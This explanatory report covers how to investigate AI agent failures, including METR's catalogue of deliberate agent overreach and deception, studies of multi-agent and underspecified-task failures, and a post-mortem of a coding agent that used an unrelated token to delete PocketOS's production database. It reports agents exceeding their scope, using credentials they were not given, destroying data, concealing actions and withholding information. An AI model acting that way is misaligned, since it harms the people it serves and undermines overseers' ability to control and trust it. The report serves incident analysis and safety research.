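- **Deception** is what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal its actions, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

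METR's catalogue includes only incidents it describes as deliberate, so it excludes innocent misunderstandings. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear out old customer files, and it deletes everything more than a year old, including records the company must keep for tax. This incident would not qualify, because the instruction allowed that reading and the agent did not knowingly go beyond it. Most of the incidents that do qualify would fall under information recognised but not acted on, so readers can't use the catalogue to compare how often that finding and the other three occur.

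The rule also requires METR to judge what an agent knew. Anthropic misjudged this in July 2026 even with full access to its own transcripts, and METR often has much less evidence. METR acknowledges that the public material on many incidents is very limited, which makes them harder to grade.

The sources of the incidents also matter. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing the most interesting after a quick look through more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Companies supplied two anonymously. Of the 24 from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models may behave worse than other companies' models, or Anthropic may publish more about their bad behavior. Readers can't tell from the catalogue which explanation is right, and using it to rank companies would penalize them for disclosing incidents.

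### Failures in teams of agents

Records of failed test runs are more detailed than press reports. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces, each a record of one run, from seven systems in which several agents work together. In some, the agents act as staff at a software company, with one writing code and another reviewing it. Six experts read about 150 of the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines each, and developed a list of 14 kinds of failure. The researchers then used OpenAI's o1 model to label the whole collection according to this list.

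Half of the 14 kinds bear on goals or context:

| Kind of failure | What the agents did | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-action mismatch | Reasoned one way and acted another | 13.2% |
| Disobeying the task specification | Broke a stated requirement or limit | 11.8% |
| Task derailment | Drifted away from the objective | 7.4% |
| Failing to ask for clarification | Went ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
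| Loss of conversation history | Lost track of recent exchanges | 2.8% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | Disregarded what a colleague had told them | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | Kept back something another agent needed | 0.85% |

The shares for all 14 kinds of failure add up to 100%, so the 6.8% for failing to ask is a share of the failures found, not of the runs. It also leaves out cases where an agent should have asked but guessed correctly instead.

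Cemri and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Three experts reached 0.88 on a set of 15 traces, after discussing their disagreements and refining the definitions between rounds. The o1 model agreed with the experts on 94% of labels, but its kappa was only 0.77. The two figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most kinds of failure are absent from most traces, so a labeller who always answered "absent" would usually be right. The model found only 77% of the failures the experts marked.

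Other researchers have had more trouble with automated labelling. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), language models used as judges can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they have the same inputs and definitions.

High agreement on labels doesn't show why agents failed, because the labels mainly describe behaviour. In one trace, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had documentation that said the username was a phone number, but it reported only that the login details were wrong, and the supervisor never asked for more. Cemri and colleagues labelled this as withholding information. A reviewer might instead suspect that the phone agent never connected the documentation to the failed login. If so, telling it to share more would achieve little.

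Cemri and colleagues see three possible reasons why a system disobeys a specification: poor system design, a poor prompt from the user, and the limits of the model. When they asked a system called ChatDev for a game with a new five-letter word each day, it wrote a program with a fixed list of words. It did so again after they explicitly ruled out a fixed list, which counts against blaming the prompt alone. In a separate experiment, they added a step in which ChatDev checked its work against the overall aim of the task, and its success rate improved by 15.6%. The model stayed the same, so some of ChatDev's earlier failures came from the way its designers had organised the work.

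The traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so the list of failures is likely to stay useful longer than the percentages. A later paper, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), divides failures differently, sorting 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81% of the detailed labels. Misreading a tool's output and poor information sharing were among the rarest labels, so a company that reviews a few dozen failures could easily conclude that its agents never misread evidence.

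Some failures can't occur in the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, because the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different people and hold private information. In that setting, agents should no longer share everything, and an action that serves one agent's user may be a failure for another agent's user.

### Experiments that leave something out of the instructions

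When researchers remove a fact from an instruction, they know exactly what the agent was missing, whereas reviewers of a real incident often have to guess. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with 48 practical tasks, such as transcribing audio or setting the permissions on a directory. They wrote one complete version of each task and six others, each with the goal, the context or the rules either ambiguous or missing. For example, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for "a suitable summary" in one version, while another version named the file without stating what to produce.

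The researchers ran five models in four kinds of scaffolding, three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the original task and obeyed all its original rules, including any the researchers had removed.

| Version of the task | Completed | Obeyed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
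| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal or the context was missing, the agents left most of the work undone, and a user would probably notice. When the rules were missing, the agents finished as often as before but broke a rule in every finished run, which someone who checked only the results would miss.

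The 0% result is weak evidence that the agents had poor judgement, though it is good evidence that people need to state their limits. The agents couldn't have read a rule that the researchers had deleted, and the researchers had deliberately supplied tools whose use would break it. In the ambiguous version of a scheduling task, the instructions even described some off-limits tools as resources for submitting the work, so a careful person might have used them too.

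The agents asked for help in only about one run in seven. The rate averaged 26.6% in NullClaw, one of the four scaffolds (the software around the model), and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three. The same five models ran in all four, so the difference came from the scaffolds. A reviewer who finds that an agent guessed when it should have asked needs to examine the scaffold before blaming the model.

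Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved by replacing the result of each run that asked with the average result, F, of the same model and scaffolding on the complete version of the task. If J is the original result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and C is 1 when the agent asked and 0 when it didn't, the estimate for each run is:

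(1 − C) × J + C × F

With this adjustment, the success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the rules were missing. Agents rarely asked about rules they didn't know existed. These estimates may be too high because they assume that every answer restored all the missing information.

*LHAW* (2026) uses a more realistic design for longer tasks. Agents can ask questions through a tool that has access to the original instructions. The study also varies how burdensome the agent believes a question to be, which matters because a real user who has to answer ten questions about a simple job may stop using the agent.

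Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models often settle on a single interpretation of an unclear request. Prompting the models to seek clarification didn't solve the problem, because they then either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

Training agents to judge when to ask seems to work better. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained this way, which asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions in one test. An agent that always asked would score 100% on that measure, so a more useful result is that the *CLEAT* agent correctly judged whether to ask 83.95% of the time on a mixture of vague and complete instructions. How often an agent asks is therefore partly its developer's choice. Anthropic penalised unnecessary questions when it trained Mythos 5, so reviewers should find out whether a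 developer did something similar before they treat an agent's silence as a failure to notice that an instruction was vague.

Performance on clear instructions was also a poor guide to performance on unclear ones. In AM-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the top two models on complete tasks but ranked fourth and fifth of five on incomplete ones. Results also varied a lot between attempts. On the incomplete versions, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts 39.9% of the time, but all three times only 11% of the time, so a reviewer learns very little from one successful rerun of a failed task.

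### Why nobody has a rate for deployed systems

To calculate how often deployed systems misjudge goals or context, researchers would need to know how many decisions the systems made and how many went wrong for that reason. Incident collections include only failures, and only some of them. Experimenters know both numbers, but they choose the tasks themselves. For example, all 288 altered tasks in AM-Bench were designed to contain a gap, and nobody knows how many everyday instructions contain one.

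The same problem affects tests that end in real incidents, such as 10 of the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* rightly warns against treating this proportion as a failure rate for commercial AI, partly because the institute had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

News coverage distorts comparisons between kinds of failure. Suppose in one year an automated benefits system wrongly refuses 1,000 people and newspapers report 10 of the refusals, while driverless cars injure 20 people and newspapers report all 20 injuries. In a database built from news reports, the injuries would look twice as common as the refusals, even though the refusals were fifty times as common. Some failures also cannot be reported by the people they harm. The patients whom the care algorithm passed over, for example, could not compare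 their scores with other people's.

Collections built from other sources have their own biases. The Loss of Control Observatory, a UK project that looks for AI systems evading human control, relies on people posting about incidents on X. It has recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Most reports came from software developers, who use agents heavily and can recognize an odd log. Reports nearly doubled between June and July. Agents may have behaved worse, but more people may also have been using them, or posting about them after the attack on Hugging Face made the news.

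Many failures never reach the public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), based on 202 privacy and ethical incidents, found that developers and users report too little. Parekh (2026), relaying reporting by Axios in the newsletter post *AI*, writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by the companies' models. Companies don't detect everything themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Even when a company knows about a failure, it may not have kept the records reviewers need to tell one finding from another.

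The collections also count different things. The AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by harm that has happened. The Loss of Control Observatory requires clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. Eurasia Review reports that on 16 October 2026 three US agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) defined a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. Robodebt harmed many people but would not meet that definition because it involved no AI agent.

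In one of the Observatory's cases, an Australian gym member's agent apparently removed someone else from the waiting list for a popular morning class, without the member's knowledge, so that the member could have the place. The agent may have known that the member would object, or it may have treated the list as just another obstacle to the booking. A post on X is unlikely to contain enough evidence to decide, so the case is counted as an agent evading control when it might have been a misunderstanding.

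Researchers haven't agreed on how to count a recurring failure. Robodebt could count as one incident, or as about 381,000 if each person who received a refund counts separately.

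## What a post-mortem should examine, worked through on one incident

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small American company that makes software for car-rental businesses. A production database holds the live data that customers rely on. The agent was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a service where developers test changes. The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were.

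Four companies were involved in the incident. PocketOS ran the agent in Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere. Cursor was using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Each company probably holds records that the others lack, so none of them could carry out a full review alone.

### The founder's account and what Railway confirmed

Almost everything public about the agent's behaviour comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. He says the agent was doing a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the keys that let one system log in to another. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove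 web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a volumeDelete command, which erased the storage volume holding the database.

Railway published its own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. He confirms the command and says the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have left 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway can check all this in its own records. Abdelwahab also describes what the agent decided and why, but Railway has no obvious way of knowing that, and he may be relying on Crane.

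Crane says that every Railway token gives full access, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment. He accepts that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped much. If Crane's domains belonged to the live service, he would have needed a production token, and Abdelwahab doesn't say that such a token can be limited to domains.

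They also differed about what was lost. Crane believed the backups had gone with the volume, and he restored a copy that was three months old. Railway later recovered all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) quotes Crane confirming the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps separate offsite backups, and the command had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Some later accounts missed the recovery, including *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026), which describes what appears to be the same incident and states that the backups could not be recovered.

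Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored, and a later legal commentary in Mondaq quotes neither company. The AI Incident Database still describes the agent as "reportedly" running Claude Opus 4.6.

### Nine steps

A review of a failure like this one needs to do nine things, roughly in this order. An earlier case supports each step.

1. Establish the intended goal from evidence older than the failure. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy before the faulty GPT-4o update, so nobody had to reconstruct the company's goal from memory.
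2. List the expectations that nobody wrote down. Exponent did this for the Cruise crash by asking what an attentive driver would have known.
3. Reconstruct exactly what reached the system. According to Huang, the email agent at Meta had lost its user's instruction before it began deleting messages.
4. Check the objective, and any proxy, against the goal. Obermeyer and colleagues did so when they compared patients' risk scores with their illnesses.
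5. Test whether the system recognises the decisive facts, both in isolation and in context. Fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 recognised signs of real systems that the original run had explained away.
6. Change those facts and re-run the incident. Claude Opus 4.7 usually stopped when a notice said that access was not permitted, which pointed to a mistaken belief about permission.
7. Find out who could have supplied the missing context or stopped the action. At Lexington, the airline and the control tower had each left out a notice about the changed taxi route.
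8. State the finding with a confidence level. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of the Mythos 5 incident because it had claimed too much about what the model believed.
9. Match the repair to the finding. Australia's government put staff back into the Robodebt process in 2017 but kept the averaging rule, and the scheme went on producing unsound debts.

The next table applies the first seven steps to PocketOS.

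| Question | Evidence needed | What is public | Provisional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did PocketOS want? | The task prompt, the project's rules and the token's history, all from before 24 April | Crane's description, and two rules that the agent quoted afterwards | A working staging environment, with live data left alone |
| What did people expect without writing it down? | Interviews, and the views of developers who don't know the outcome | Crane's complaints, and Railway's advertised 48-hour delay | That the agent would ask before deleting anything, and use keys only for their purpose |
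| What reached the agent? | The model's full input before each action, including the source of the volume's ID | The final command | Unknown |
| Did the objective fit the goal? | The prompt, and how Anthropic and Cursor trained and scored the agent | Only that the task was routine | No sign of a wrong objective in the task; training unknown |
| Does the model recognise the decisive facts? | Answers from fresh copies, with and without the full record | The agent's explanation after the event | Perhaps not |
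| Would different facts have changed its action? | Re-runs against a simulated Railway account | Nothing | Unknown |
| Who could have stopped it? | Approval settings, token settings, backup settings and API logs | The accounts by Crane and Railway | PocketOS and Railway; probably Cursor |

### What PocketOS wanted and what its rules covered

Crane says that PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but he has not published the file that contains them. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted two of the rules. It was never to guess, and it was never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git is the program developers use to track versions of their code.

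Deleting a cloud volume isn't a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover it. A human developer would see that the rule was meant to protect work that nobody could recover, and would apply it to a database too. But if this was the agent's strongest rule against destructive actions, PocketOS hadn't written down all the limits it wanted. A reviewer would need the rules as they stood on 24 April, with a version history to show that nobody had edited them since.

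PocketOS seems not to have written down the expectation that a token created for one job shouldn't be used for another. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes a test for a similar expectation. In one example, an agent can't complete a request on GitHub because its user's token no longer works. It searches the places where credentials are stored, finds nobody else's, and reports the problem. The test rates this as acceptable. In an invented variant, the agent finds and uses a colleague's token, which the test rates as a severe violation. The PocketOS agent might pass a test based on ownership, since the token it used belonged to PocketOS, so reviewers also have to ask what PocketOS had created the token for.

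Hindsight can make other expectations look more obvious than they were, such as the expectation that an agent should check before deleting any volume on Railway. Before the incident, Abdelwahab had told users in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* that they would get a 48-hour grace period. A developer who had read this could reasonably have thought that a mistaken deletion was easy to undo. Reviewers could test the expectation by showing the agent's situation to several developers who don't know the outcome and asking them what they would check first.

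### What reached the agent

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that nobody has publicly reconstructed the instructions that could reach the agent. The most informative missing record is probably the one that gave the agent the volume's ID. The command identified one volume by a long string of characters, which the agent must have got from a file or the output of an earlier command.

If the word "production" appeared beside the ID, that would suggest the agent failed to recognise information it had; otherwise, the information was missing. The agent later wrote that it had assumed "deleting a staging volume via the API would be scoped to staging only", and that it hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the ID. So the volume may have served both, in which case the agent was partly right about what it was deleting. Railway could probably settle this from its records.

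The agent's explanation has the same limits as the Replit agent's confession. To show that the agent had the rules it later quoted, reviewers would have to find them in the request Cursor sent to the model just before the deletion.

Nothing public suggests that PocketOS gave the agent a bad objective. A problem could still lie in the agent's training, as Anthropic now thinks was partly the case with Mythos 5, but nobody has reported whether anything similar applies to Opus 4.6.

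### The tests a review could run

Reviewers could give fresh copies of Opus 4.6 the outputs the agent saw and ask which environment the volume belonged to. They could then insert the same question into the full record just before the deletion and compare the answers.

Reviewers could then re-run the incident repeatedly from the same point, using a simulated Railway account, and count how often the agent still deletes the volume.

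| Change to the record | What a large fall in deletions would suggest |
|---|---|
| Label the volume "production" | The agent lacked or had missed the fact that the volume held live data. |
| State that deletion through the API is immediate and takes the backups too | The agent was relying on being able to undo it. |
| State that the token is only for managing domains | The agent had treated finding a token as permission to use it. |
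| Extend the git rule to every kind of deletion | The written rule was too narrow. |

If none of these changes made much difference, reviewers would have to consider that the agent recognised the risk and went ahead anyway.

Twenty re-runs may be too few. Suppose the agent still deletes the volume in 5% of runs after one of these changes, and the runs are independent. The chance of no deletions in 20 runs is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so seeing none would be weak evidence that the change had solved the problem. With 60 runs, the chance falls to about 5%.

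The closest published experiment used much smaller models. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?*, hid a password with unlimited access in a database and gave agents less access than some of their tasks required. Agents found and used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, but in most trials they never saw it. When they did see it, Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 trials and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34.

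Both figures come from an analysis that Kaya and colleagues added after seeing their first results. They learned little from the test they had planned in advance, because the agents in it never found the password. The experiment can't show what Opus 4.6 would do, but it does show that reviewers estimating how often an agent would misuse a key should count only the runs in which it found one.

### Who could have stopped the deletion

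PocketOS had left a token with account-wide access in a file that the agent could read. Some people on social media criticised Crane for giving the agent so much access, and he replied that he hadn't given it the token and that the agent had found it, according to Information Age. Both descriptions are accurate, but only PocketOS could have moved the file. Crane says he would never have stored the token there if he had known what it could do.

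Railway already gave people who deleted a volume on its website 48 hours to reconsider, but did not do the same for deletions through its API. Crane says that Railway's chief executive replied to his first public message by saying that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". If so, the chief executive misunderstood his own product in the same way as his customer. Railway's documentation did warn that wiping a volume deletes its backups but, as with the compass heading at Lexington, nothing drew anyone's attention to this information at the moment of decision.

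Cursor's part is the hardest to judge. Crane quotes its documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He doesn't say whether those guardrails were on, or whether Cursor asked anybody to approve the command. Mondaq's commentary states that the agent's configuration did not enforce manual approval, but gives no source. The command was an ordinary web request, so a filter designed to catch file deletions might have let it through. Cursor's logs should show whether a filter checked the command and whether a person approved it.

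### A guess, and the access that made it disastrous

On one reading, the agent caused the loss by guessing. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it used a token meant for other work. Even if staging and production had been separate, it would have destroyed a staging volume that somebody might have needed. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage but left the agent just as likely to guess next time.

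Mondaq's commentary gives the other reading, in which the agent is almost incidental. It lists four failures: a token with too much power, no confirmation before deletion, backups kept beside the data, and no human approval. Any employee or contractor with the same access might have taken the same shortcut. The commentary wrongly describes the command as unauthenticated. Railway says it carried a valid token, so a stricter check on who was calling would not have stopped it.

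Kaya and colleagues found evidence for both readings. With default settings, the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models and from 0% to 15% across databases. When they used a script, with no AI involved, to make typical mistakes, the minimum backups that vendors recommend undid every loss of protected records on the four databases they tested. Restricting the agents' permissions worked less consistently, because an agent that is allowed to delete single records can still delete the wrong ones. Kaya and colleagues work on a database tool, so they have some interest in how people connect agents to databases.

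They also compare PocketOS with the Replit deletion and with a February 2026 case in which an agent working for DataTalks.Club destroyed a database and its automatic snapshots. In all three, the agent's instructions did not prevent the deletion, and the data survived because a copy existed where the agent couldn't reach it.

For PocketOS, the case for fixing access and backups first is strong because Railway has confirmed those faults and the repairs work whatever the agent's reasons were. But a review that ended there would do little to help Cursor's other customers, whose agents will come across different keys.

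### The finding and the repairs

The evidence supports different degrees of confidence in different parts of the finding:

- High confidence: one token allowed an immediate deletion that PocketOS had no way to reverse. Crane and Railway agree on this.
- Moderate confidence: the agent exceeded its scope. This depends on Crane's account of the task, though the command itself fits it.
- Low confidence: the agent lacked the information that the volume held live data, and acted without checking. Only its own explanation supports this.

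The provisional finding about the agent is therefore "information missing". If a transcript showed that the agent wrote that the volume was in production and deleted it anyway, the finding would change to "information recognised but not acted on".

Reviewers should hesitate to draw that conclusion without a transcript. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* argues that a harmful action alone can't establish that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes, and that researchers investigating alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's withdrawn explanation of the Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to assume that a new incident will have a benign explanation too.

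Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including deletions through its API, and also delays the deletion of backups. It is reconsidering how customers choose a token. These repairs fit the high-confidence finding well. Abdelwahab writes that the issue "can't happen moving forward", which is fair for deleting whole volumes. But the delay may not help if an agent uses a stray token to change data inside a database.

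The right fix depends on what the tests show. If the agent lacked information about the volume's status, Railway could show the environment and the affected services before accepting a deletion. If the rule was too narrow, PocketOS should rewrite it. If the agent identified the risk and went ahead anyway, neither change would be enough, and PocketOS would need a block that works regardless of the model's output. In any case, PocketOS should store its tokens where the agent can't access them and keep a recent backup with another provider.

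### Records, access and METR's proposals

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) rates the evidence on PocketOS and lists the records that would raise the rating, which cover the prompt, the agent's plan, its tool calls, the credentials, the infrastructure, the backups, the timeline and the losses. The records also have to be linked, so that a reviewer can match an entry in Railway's log to a particular step by the agent. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep such information and give it to investigators on request.

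An agent's own report is a poor substitute for these records. In Kaya and colleagues' experiment, the agent left no usable account of the damage in at least 20% of the trials that caused any, mostly because the agent ran out of turns first. Reviewers also need logs that the agent can't alter. In October 2026, METR urged companies to protect their tools for observing agents as carefully as they protect security-critical systems.

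METR set out how outside researchers could investigate serious incidents in *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* (July 2026). It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to lead the deepest investigations or at least review them thoroughly. According to The Decoder, an investigation should establish:

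- which models were involved, in what conditions and with which safeguards active
- how the agent's reasoning changed during the incident, and whether it deceived people or colluded with other agents
- whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour
- whether the developer's planned repairs would deal with the cause.

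The researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. METR also suggests training a model without parts of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

In the PocketOS incident, investigators with this access could find out whether Opus 4.6 was rewarded in training for using a key it found to get past a blocked login. METR's questions are mostly for the model's developer, so someone would still have to examine how PocketOS stored its token and why Railway's API had no delay.

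### What the law requires companies to report

The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, which it defines by their results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines in Article 73 as two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other cases.

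The European Commission's reporting templates cover when the incident began, ended and was discovered, which product and version it involved, what went wrong, and the likely cause. They leave definite root causes to a final report. Developers who sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to analysing the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed.

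A company could truthfully answer the template's two questions about cause with "the agent deleted the wrong volume" without settling any of the four findings. To learn more, a regulator could ask what the system had received, what its user wanted, and how the company knows.

PocketOS's loss would probably not have triggered a report under these rules. The deletion disrupted its customers over a weekend, but Railway recovered the data, and the disruption probably does not count as serious harm to property. California's law, SB 53, covers critical safety incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and New York has adopted the same definition. People know about the PocketOS deletion because Crane chose to post about it.

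### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing narrower findings first. PocketOS could not have paid for one. Crane spent the day after the deletion helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Re-running a few minutes of an agent's work takes far less effort, but someone must first rebuild the environment and recover the transcript. Cursor and Anthropic are better placed to do this, and they would learn things that apply to all their customers.

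Transcripts from a case like this can contain passwords and the personal details of people who rented cars. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover identities from disguised data. Reviewers could work on the premises of the company that holds the original records, or personal details could be replaced with invented ones before a re-run. If details are replaced, the company would need to repeat part of the test privately on the original records to check that the replacements hadn't changed the agent's behaviour. Before sharing any records, PocketOS should also cancel any token that appears in them.

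Anthropic and Cursor have legitimate reasons to keep training data and some instructions secret. If they redact parts of a report, reviewers can state where the redactions affected the conclusions, as Wijk and colleagues did in the Hugging Face investigation. The companies could still disclose several important facts about PocketOS without revealing trade secrets: whether the volume carried a production label, whether anyone approved the command, and which of the customer's rules reached the model.

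### A shorter review for minor incidents

Most failures don't justify all nine steps, but some deserve an hour of review even though they did no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents ran without asking for approval and could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables there. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything, and the organisation didn't treat the deletions as security incidents. On another task, agents with the same access could have caused a serious loss.

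For a near miss or a small loss, one person who wasn't involved could save the transcript that day and answer five questions:

1. What did the user want, and what did the agent do?
2. What information did the agent have just before it acted?
3. What is the worst thing it could have done with the same access?
4. Which of the four findings fits best, and how sure is the reviewer?
5. Who will change what, and by when?

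If the record is easy to replay, the reviewer can also change one fact in it and rerun the system a few times, though so few runs will only catch large effects.

The full procedure is worthwhile if the failure harmed people outside the organisation, if the agent concealed what it did, if the same thing has happened before, or if the answer to the third question is something nobody could undo. An organisation can also ask the third question before any incident. If PocketOS had done so when Crane created the domain token, a test on an empty project would have shown that the token could delete a volume.
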